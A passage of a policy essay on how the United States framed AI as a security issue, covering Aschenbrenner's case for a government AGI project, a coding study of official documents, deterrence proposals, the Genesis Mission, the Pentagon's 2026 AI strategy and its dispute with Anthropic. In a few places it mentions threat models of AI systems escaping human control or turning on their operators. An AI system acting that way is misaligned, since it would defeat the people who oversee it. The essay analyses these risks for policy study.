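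Later events give less support to Futerman's claim about funding. He argued that AGI might be so expensive that only emergency government spending could fund it. In that case, securitization would bring AGI closer, and refusing to securitize would allow a pause with little sacrifice. The New Atlantis cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. It notes that this is about the same as the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced with partners in January 2025. Companies were ready to spend on that scale without a national project.

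### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy and state control

Aschenbrenner already replies to much of this in his essays, and *Lock Down the Labs* presents his case for secrecy. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has everything the developer spent years and billions of dollars to make. Laboratories also have algorithmic secrets, which he thinks could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and he complains that laboratories protect these secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up would. Google DeepMind, which may have had the best security of any laboratory, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance of stopping theft by the most capable states.

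On this view, poor security would produce the desperate race that Futerman fears. If China stole an AI system able to do AI research, the American lead would vanish immediately and neither country could risk stopping for safety. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights even after a crash effort by a private company to protect them. Only something close to a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%. Such a project would keep data centres off outside networks, vet and monitor the researchers, and limit their freedom to leave. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* similarly concludes that an AI Manhattan Project would probably need more security than most of the sealed, guarded facilities where Americans now handle highly classified material.

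Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could help sustain a chain reaction. Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published American figure to check his result against, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed their project. Some historians doubt that the mistake was decisive, because German army researchers learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement but still thought pure graphite too expensive. The example still shows that withholding one result can mislead a rival, and that scientists did so before any government project existed to make them.

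Aschenbrenner's argument for state control does not depend on China. He calls private control the radical option and writes that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever made, a company's chief executive should not command it, just as Elon Musk should not command the nuclear arsenal. He argues that democracies have laws, courts and generals who can refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

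He also says in a footnote that a new project probably should not repeat the wartime secrecy that kept Congress from knowing about the bomb, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. An informed Congress would be a real enabling audience, which the Manhattan Project never had. It is less clear how several hundred legislators could stay informed about a project whose researchers worked under constant surveillance in sealed rooms.

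He considers a treaty on safety "fanciful". He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. If a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement could win outright. He would offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits in exchange for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

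Aschenbrenner and Futerman agree that a tight race would be extremely dangerous, but disagree about whether a government that had mobilized to win would use its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner expects a sane chain of command to do so, though he admits he is not confident the government would be competent. Futerman's doubts have more historical support, but not overwhelmingly more, because the Manhattan Project scientists knew how to control the weapon they built. Officials might be more willing to stop if they feared that their own AI would turn on them.

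### Counting threats and risks in American documents

Aschenbrenner's language was familiar in Washington, but some official documents described AI in quite different terms. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 texts by American government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the media. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents on AI and security, added statements from scientific groups and think tanks, and took news coverage mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*. They then coded passages for 30 themes, which they drew from securitization theory and revised after a first reading.

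The most frequent codes were "security", with 1,367 passages, and "risk", with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575 and "regulation" 457. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

They found two grammars in the government texts, one of threat and one of risk, which correspond to Corry's distinction between enemies to defend against and risks to regulate. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, was their main example of the threat grammar. They set it against Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and gave each code as a share of all the codings in the document:

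| Code | Commission report (2019) | Biden's order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. "Risk" accounted for 42.24 percent of the codings in Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Some government texts used neither the language of security nor the language of risk. In September 2024, for example, Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave a speech on AI and development that mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

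Most of the technical organizations described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists from several countries issued statements that warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore treat these statements as risk-based macrosecuritization. They classify the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based macrosecuritization because it compared AI with nuclear war. Aschenbrenner was an exception among the experts because he described a national threat and named a rival.

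The two government documents differ greatly, but it is hard to say why. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the difference reflects the institutions that produced them, since a national security commission has a mandate to look for military threats. They also consider whether it reflects the president, because most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and note that a 2020 Trump order was about trustworthy AI in federal agencies. The documents also differ in genre, and an executive order is bound to contain a lot of regulation because it tells agencies what to do.

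The study has other limits. The researchers chose texts by relevance and influence, not at random, and their article doesn't list all 25. It reports no check that a second person independently coding the same passages would reach similar figures. The researchers also thank Futerman for comments, so their article and his essay are not entirely independent applications of the theory.

One of the study's figures suggests that its "militarization" code partly measures a document's subject. The highest share reported, 43.7 percent, comes from a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators without recommending policy. A neutral report on military AI will mention the military often, so the code cannot show by itself that a writer is asking for exceptional measures. The study does establish that American officials had two ways of discussing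 AI as a security matter before the calls for an AGI project, and that only one of them required a rival. Word counts cannot show whether anyone accepted either one.

### When national alarm protects other countries

Futerman treats national securitization as a danger to everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of his argument about AI races but disagree with him on this point. They think securitization's effect depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes and responds to the threat.

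A government worried that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon against its citizens might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also make other countries safer. Similarly, a government that prevents loss of control over an advanced system or AI-assisted cyberattacks at home reduces the danger abroad.

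Even a measure aimed at a rival can help. If Washington made companies guard their model weights to stop China from copying them, that would also keep the weights from terrorists. The two researchers note that the United States renounced biological weapons before the treaty banning them, partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. They suggest that national action can be a first step towards a treaty because a government can mobilize its own agencies much more easily than it can organize a negotiation.

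Their argument treats locking down the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner proposes, as helpful whatever the motive, but treats his proposed race to superintelligence as harmful because it encourages other governments to spend more, take less care and perhaps bomb a rival's data centres. Futerman accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights would be useful. He thinks the government could require both through normal politics, without declaring an emergency or creating the Project.

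Normal regulation may not provide the security Aschenbrenner wants. Guarding a company against ordinary industrial spies is a matter for such regulation, but he wants protection from a determined state, which would mean intrusive vetting and the threat of prison for leaks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar distinction. They regard Biden's reporting rules as normal politics, comparable to the rules for medicines and aircraft, but think that government registration and control of every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

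They would prefer to manage AI through risk regulation and eventually through ordinary politics. They admit that this approach also has drawbacks, because a government that constantly warns of diffuse risks can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. The approach also relies on trust between governments, which is scarce in the situation Aschenbrenner describes.

### Other plans

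Critics of a national AGI project offered several alternatives. Within days of the commission's report, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, issued a public statement calling the race to AGI a "suicide race". He argued that nobody knows how to control a system better than people at all cognitive work, so the country that built it first would not be in charge. He said that AGI would itself threaten American national security. Tegmark kept the commission's referent object but changed the threat, which would make caution the patriotic choice.

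*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, opposed a Manhattan Project on strategic grounds. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used as their example of the threat grammar. The paper predicted that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. It called this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and proposed combining it with keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and strengthening American chip production. The plan assumes that each government can tell roughly how close its rivals are to superintelligence. But satellites might not detect a breakthrough in algorithms, and a government that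 misjudged a rival's progress could start a war despite the deterrent.

*The Manhattan Trap*, written by Futerman and Corin Katzke and released around the start of 2025, argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence brings decisive power, racing to build it risks the war and loss of control that Rendall and colleagues also warn of, and whoever commands the winning system could escape democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather nobody raced but will race if it cannot be sure of the others. Better verification could solve such a dilemma. Aschenbrenner sees something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Which view is right depends largely on whether a secret project could finish before anyone noticed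 it, and on whether its owners could control the result.

Other researchers planned for what should happen if the project went ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block training new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, and another body would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, including the discovery of an unacceptable risk. This is a practical answer to Futerman's worry that nobody in a race would be able to stop, because the power to stop would exist before an emergency. However, the board's members would still receive the same intelligence reports about China as everyone else.

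### What the public and Congress accepted

The commission had little support from public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The survey cannot measure how talk of a race affects opinion, because that requires randomly assigning people different arguments.

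Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe isolated the effect of framing on opinions about military AI in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some respondents read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, while others read about the risks of an arms race or the threat that AI poses to humanity. Neither the nationalist message nor the one about humanity measurably changed their views on policy, but reading about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. The survey did not ask about a national AGI project. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day might respond differently. Reading a single paragraph is also much weaker exposure to a message than hearing years of speeches.

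Congress was the enabling audience for the commission's proposal, and it seemed receptive. In February 2025, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. But legislators could want to beat China without backing the commission's program, and neither the defence authorization act that Congress passed in December 2024 nor the next one, which Trump signed in December 2025, created it.

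The second act did mention AGI, but in the theory's terms, Congress politicized the issue without securitizing it. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study advanced systems, including any that might approach or achieve AGI, and to propose policies for adopting them and managing their risks. Congress set an early 2027 deadline for the committee's report.

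Aschenbrenner's more detailed predictions had not come true by the spring of 2026 either. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essays' forecasts, found that by May the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for such a project. Aschenbrenner had given a range from late 2026 to 2028, so his forecast could still prove right. The commission's request is easier to judge, because its audience shared its worry about China but declined to include the measures it asked for in at least two defence bills.

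One likely reason is that companies were already building what the commission wanted the government to fund. Roosevelt had to pay for the atomic bomb because no firm would have built one on its own. In 2025, a legislator who wanted America to reach AGI first could reasonably conclude that private investors were already funding the work, and that the government could help more cheaply with permits and electricity than with a new Manhattan Project.

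## The Genesis Mission of November 2025

On 24 November 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific research with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, as the US-China commission had done a year earlier when it asked Congress for a program to reach AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and still builds the country's nuclear warheads, but it also funds much civilian physics, chemistry and biology. Its role alone therefore does not show whether Genesis is a military program.

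### The opening and the instructions

In the first section of the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump places America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He names no opponent and mentions neither China nor AGI anywhere in the order. America stands to lose its lead rather than its existence, so this is barely a securitizing move by the Copenhagen School's definition.

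The sections that follow are operative clauses in Hart's sense. They require the secretary of energy to build an American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models trained on them, and robotic laboratories. He had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computers, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge. The challenges had to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microelectronics; the list did not include weapons.

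Removing the sentence about the Manhattan Project would not change any of these instructions. The order also provides no money, and it makes an instruction depend on congressional appropriations in seven places.

Companies take part by agreement, and the order does not compel them to do anything, whereas the DX rating that the commission had wanted would have. The secretary must draft standard contracts for them and decide who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. By February 2026 the department had signed up Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

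The security rules are stricter than a purely civilian program would need. The platform must meet "applicable" classification and supply-chain requirements, outside collaborators must comply with export controls, and anyone who wants access must pass "the highest standards of vetting and authorization". But the order creates no new kind of secret and suspends no existing law, so it fails the test of exception. Basaran's work on airports suggests that ordinary rules can still extend security restrictions. A university chemist who wants to use the platform may now face checks designed for weapons data, and no official has to declare an emergency to impose them.

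### Civilian, dual-use and weapons work

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges of its own. By July other agencies had joined, and the list had grown to 33. The department's *Genesis Mission* describes each challenge and sorts them into five groups: health, industry, infrastructure and energy, scientific discovery, and protection from threats.

A challenge counts as weapons work if its product is a weapon, a part for one or the material to make one. The remaining challenges in the group on threats count as dual-use, as does any challenge in another group for which the White House named the Pentagon as a partner. All other challenges count as civilian.

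| Kind of work | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 20 | Childhood cancer, fusion energy, the electric grid, particle physics |
| Dual-use | 10 | Quantum systems, industrial biology, detecting biological threats, tracing nuclear material |
| Weapons | 3 | Weapon design, materials for nuclear warheads, nuclear weapons production |

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. A stricter classification would count tracing nuclear debris to its source as weapons work, because the department wants that ability to make American threats of retaliation credible. Microelectronics is civilian by this rule, although the department also wants the chips for national security. For comparison, NEI Magazine counted three challenges about nuclear weapons and deterrence in the February list, and seven about civil nuclear development.

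The official headings are a poor guide to which projects are military, which is a good reason to sort projects by what they produce. "Ensuring American Space Superiority" is in the group on threats, but much of the work it describes is for NASA, including spacecraft design and a Moon base. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components under "Building American Industrial Strength".

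### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Department of Energy, is responsible for US nuclear warheads and oversees the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes the NNSA's part in the mission as classified AI development, data management and advanced models. According to a department fact sheet, the NNSA and the department's civilian offices are under "shared governance", with common standards and milestones.

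The Department of Energy's February list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, includes specific weapons projects. One would have AI agents invent and test ways of purifying plutonium, cutting months of work to days. Another would digitise eight decades of records, including records of classified nuclear tests that survive only on paper or in photographs. In July the Pentagon and the NNSA added a joint challenge to design weapon components and whole systems in months instead of years. That challenge does use superiority rhetoric, since it is justified on the grounds that adversaries intend to speed up their own weapons work and the United States "cannot risk falling behind".

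It is hard to credit this work to Genesis or its wartime language. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the NNSA had a budget of $25.4 billion in fiscal 2026 and that the administration asked for $7.4 billion more for 2027. An agency of that size, with its own supercomputers, would probably have used AI for weapons design even without comparisons to the Manhattan Project.

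### Where the money came from

In July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments from more than 15 agencies but did not break the total down by agency. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) gives figures for some of them. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the year after. The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for test facilities and $100 million for datasets.

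If those sums all belong to the $5 billion, roughly 30 percent is Pentagon money for dual-use or weapons work, and 10 percent is plainly civilian. Nobody outside the government can classify the remaining $3 billion or so as military or civilian. The Pentagon's share is also weak evidence of weapons spending, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, talked mostly about quantum computing, biological manufacturing and weak supply chains.

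The Department of Energy's own awards lean towards civilian science. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for work on the challenges, and in July it selected 278 projects. In October its Office of Science, which funds basic research, awarded another $159 million. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists, among others, projects to simulate a fusion device, build a database of RNA structures, improve enzymes and find geothermal energy. One project is designing microchips to survive space and high radiation, and the armed forces could use these too.

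"Commitments," however, can include both money an agency already has and money it hopes Congress will give it. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion was for a fiscal year that had not begun. The administration's main request for Genesis-related work, $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, also depended on Congress. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, that money would have come out of the Office of Science, whose budget was to fall from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. Most of the apparent increase would therefore have been a transfer.

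Congress refused the transfer. The House bill left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science about $8.5 billion, including support for Genesis. House appropriators also asked for more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure (AGU, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis funding at about $467.8 million across three of the department's offices. The NNSA had requested an increase of nearly sixteen times that amount.

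Neither bill had become law by late November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Energy Department was running at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. So Genesis finished its first year without a 2027 appropriation, and agencies paid for it from their ordinary budgets. Companies promised another $2.5 billion in kind, such as computing time and access to models.

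Some of the program is existing work under a new name. The challenge on veterans' health, for example, extends a partnership between the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Energy that began in 2016 and had already produced more than 50 publications. China's provinces similarly presented their older plans as responses to Beijing. The call for proposals, however, was new. It drew over 5,000 applications, which the Department of Energy called the largest response in its history, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*.

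The harder complaint to answer is that Genesis takes money from other science. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports the first awards alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, disputed reports in November that his office was diverting research funds to it. Whether or not his office diverted funds, the 2027 request shows that the administration was willing to fund AI by shrinking the Office of Science, but Congress was not.

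### After one year

By late November 2026 the department had unveiled the platform, chosen 297 projects and started a graduate fellowship. A consortium of outside organisations had grown from about 40 members in July to about 70. The unveiling does not show whether the department met the August target in substance, because the target required a working capability on a named challenge and the department could unveil the platform before it did much.

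Gil told FedScoop that the program was "limited by funding" and that much work remained before AI could use many of the government's datasets. Scientific instruments also needed upgrading. The official aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and a year is too soon to judge whether the program will succeed.

Genesis has a mixed result on the acceptance test and is so far politicized but not securitized. Trump needed nobody's consent to launch it, so the audience that mattered was the appropriators, who liked the program but would not fund it in the way he asked. Roosevelt's War Department could hide the purpose of the atomic bomb's budget from most of Congress, whereas Gil has to give demonstrations to committee staff.

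### Science policy in wartime language

The best argument for reading the military language as packaging is that the comparison with the Manhattan Project changed little about the program. Twenty of the 33 challenges are civilian, the Department of Energy publishes the list, and scientists compete openly for the money. The main goal is a productivity target, which the United States could reach without defeating a rival.

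Gil also seems to choose his language for his listeners. In April he told a Washington think tank that America could not afford to fall behind China in AI-enabled science and that the program would need more from Congress, adding, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." Two months earlier, describing how he talked to the laboratories, he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that the department does not tell physicists that AI is the most important thing in the world, and that the mission's story "puts the science and the engineering first". Otherwise, he thought, people would say it was not their cup of tea. DARPA's Robert Cooper did something similar when he talked up Japan to Congress, though Gil has not admitted to exaggerating and may well mean both things.

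### A civilian program in a security institution

The rival case rests on who controls the platform and how easily they could change its use, not on what Trump or Gil meant. Every year the secretary of energy reviews the list of challenges to reflect "emerging national needs" and the administration's research priorities. He consults the president's science adviser and an interagency council but does not need a vote in Congress. Under the order, he reports annually to the president.

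The six fields listed in the order did not include weapons. Three months later the department's list of challenges included nuclear weapons, and by July it included conventional weapons too. The Pentagon's planned contribution would rise more than sixfold in a year. The platform is general, so redirecting it would not require new machines. A model that plans experiments on battery materials can be retrained for warhead materials, and the vetting rules already allow officials to decide who may stay on the system. This is close to the routine security work that the Paris School describes.

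The weapons work in the Genesis Mission may be weak evidence of a military framing. The Department of Energy has housed both weapons and open science for decades, and the Office of Science has not become a branch of the weapons program. Any list of challenges the department wrote was bound to include nuclear ones. The weapons work may have grown between February and July only because the Pentagon joined in July and brought its own interests.

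The view that the military framing is packaging fits the program's first year better, at least for the civilian majority of the program. The warning about redirection is about what could happen later, so an open competition in 2026 does not refute it.

Several facts would help to separate the two, and most of them are ordinary administrative records:

- How the platform's computing time divides between civilian users, the NNSA and the Pentagon, and who gives way when there is too little.
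- What the $5 billion consists of, by agency and year, and whether the Pentagon's money buys separate projects or a say over shared ones.
- How many civilian researchers fail the vetting or have their results classified.
- Which challenges the secretary adds and drops each year, and what reason he gives.
- What the laboratories planned to do with AI before November 2025.

The last of these is the baseline that the persistence test needs, but computing time may give the earliest warning. A list of challenges can stay the same for years while weapons work takes up a growing share of computing time. If the NNSA's share is classified, outsiders would first notice its growth through longer waits for other users.

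## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. He gave the order in a six-page memorandum to senior commanders and officials, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). One sentence of it told the armed forces to use the new science platform of the Genesis Mission, which Trump had launched less than seven weeks earlier. The Pentagon's program is clearly military, while it is debatable whether Genesis is. It is harder to establish what the talk of a race added to the Pentagon's program, because the Pentagon was already buying AI for war.

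### The race and the orders

Hegseth mentions a race five times in the six-page strategy. The phrase "the AI arms race" appears in a paragraph about building systems from replaceable parts, where he treats it as a settled fact. He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without naming a rival, and he says that the United States is already ahead. He may say more in the classified annex, which went out separately and covers further projects.

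The orders are much more specific. Hegseth starts seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new tactics, Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but its one-line description is too vague to show what will be built. Of the last two, one gives three million staff access to commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and the other uses AI agents for office work.

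Other instructions apply across the department:

| Order | Who must carry it out | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least three more projects to follow the first seven | Every service, command and agency | 30 days |
| Hand over catalogues of their data | Services and other components | 30 days |
| Appoint an AI integration lead | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | 30 days |
| Submit plans for hiring AI staff | Every component | 60 days |
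| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | Chief Digital and AI Office | 90 days |
| Put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition | 180 days |
| Demonstrate the seven projects to their users | Project leaders | Six months |

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed in November 2026, must also get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

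The memorandum's one explicit judgement on safety is Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean whether a model does what people intend. Because the sentence comes in a paragraph about the pace of deployment, some officials may have read it as a remark about getting offices to agree. His list of "blockers" to eliminate is clearer, because it includes testing, evaluation and certification. He wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" but does not say how much risk would be too much.

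### Why a directive is different

Hegseth's readers take orders from him, whereas Aschenbrenner had to persuade his, and the US-China commission could only make recommendations to Congress. Contracting officers who leave out the "any lawful use" clause are breaking a rule, whatever they think of the arms race. In Hart's terms, the sentences about the race are recitals and the deadlines are operative clauses, and Hegseth had the authority to write both.

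Hegseth did not need a new enabling audience either, because Congress had supplied the money before he announced the race. He planned to use existing program funds, money from the One Big Beautiful Bill (the 2025 tax and spending law), and a reserve held back from other budgets.

A directive still cannot override a statute, and subordinates can obey it in name only. An agency that has to name three projects within 30 days will be tempted to pick three it already has, as China's provinces did after 2017. Hegseth also included existing work in his memorandum. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* notes that GenAI.mil had started a month earlier. The rules on sharing data came from a memorandum of May 2021. The waiver board, the 30-day rule for new models and the contract clause look more like real changes.

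The Pentagon also publicised the strategy. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), Hegseth issued it with two companion memoranda and gave a speech about them on 12 January. The department promised in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, a press release, to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". No order in the memorandum defines that goal, so there is no way to judge whether the department has met it.

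### Signs of implementation

Officials carried out at least some of the orders. By mid-2026, the CDAO was listing projects from the memorandum on its website, and GenAI.mil was offering Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its own AI strategy for publication in April.

The memorandum gives no total budget. The Pentagon planned to spend far more on Genesis in fiscal 2027, but Genesis is a separate program with its own list of challenges, so that spending is poor evidence of what Hegseth's orders did.

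The Barrier Removal Board is the hardest part of the strategy to judge from outside because the memorandum does not require it to publish its waivers. Even a count of them would be of little use, since waiving a duplicate security form would count the same as waiving a test of whether a targeting system works. The contract clause, by contrast, led to a public dispute that reached two courts.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

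Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had been a trusted supplier. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision.

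In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. The Pentagon had therefore made this demand of Anthropic before the memorandum extended it to all its AI suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, although under his own memorandum officials had until 8 July to put the new clause into contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was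 thus threatening both to exclude Claude as a danger and to compel its supply as a necessity.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Agencies obeyed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons work in Genesis, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, although the company was one of the Energy Department's partners in the mission.

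Michael kept negotiating throughout. On 2 March, he described Anthropic in writing as an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### What each side wanted to protect

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to Anthropic having a say in how the military uses Claude. In his risk assessment, Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to a veto over operations. He said the company had suggested in December that commanders would have to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that a company could secretly change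 how its model behaves. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

That is a serious argument. A company that makes artillery shells does not choose the targets, and a commander cannot plan an operation if a supplier may object halfway through. The argument would apply even if the supplier's objections were wise, because officers answer to elected leaders and the supplier does not.

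Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it appears to, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that its limits existed only in the contract, and that once the military had installed a model, the company could neither see how people used it nor switch it off.

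### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, concerns what "an adversary" might do. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not considered milder measures, and his risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with the company, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence, as the rules required. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

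Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the second designation and refused on 8 April to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

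The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" where the older law refers to an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority therefore did not require hostile intent, only that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the Pentagon does with it. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had not first followed the procedure it owed the company, but called the error harmless.

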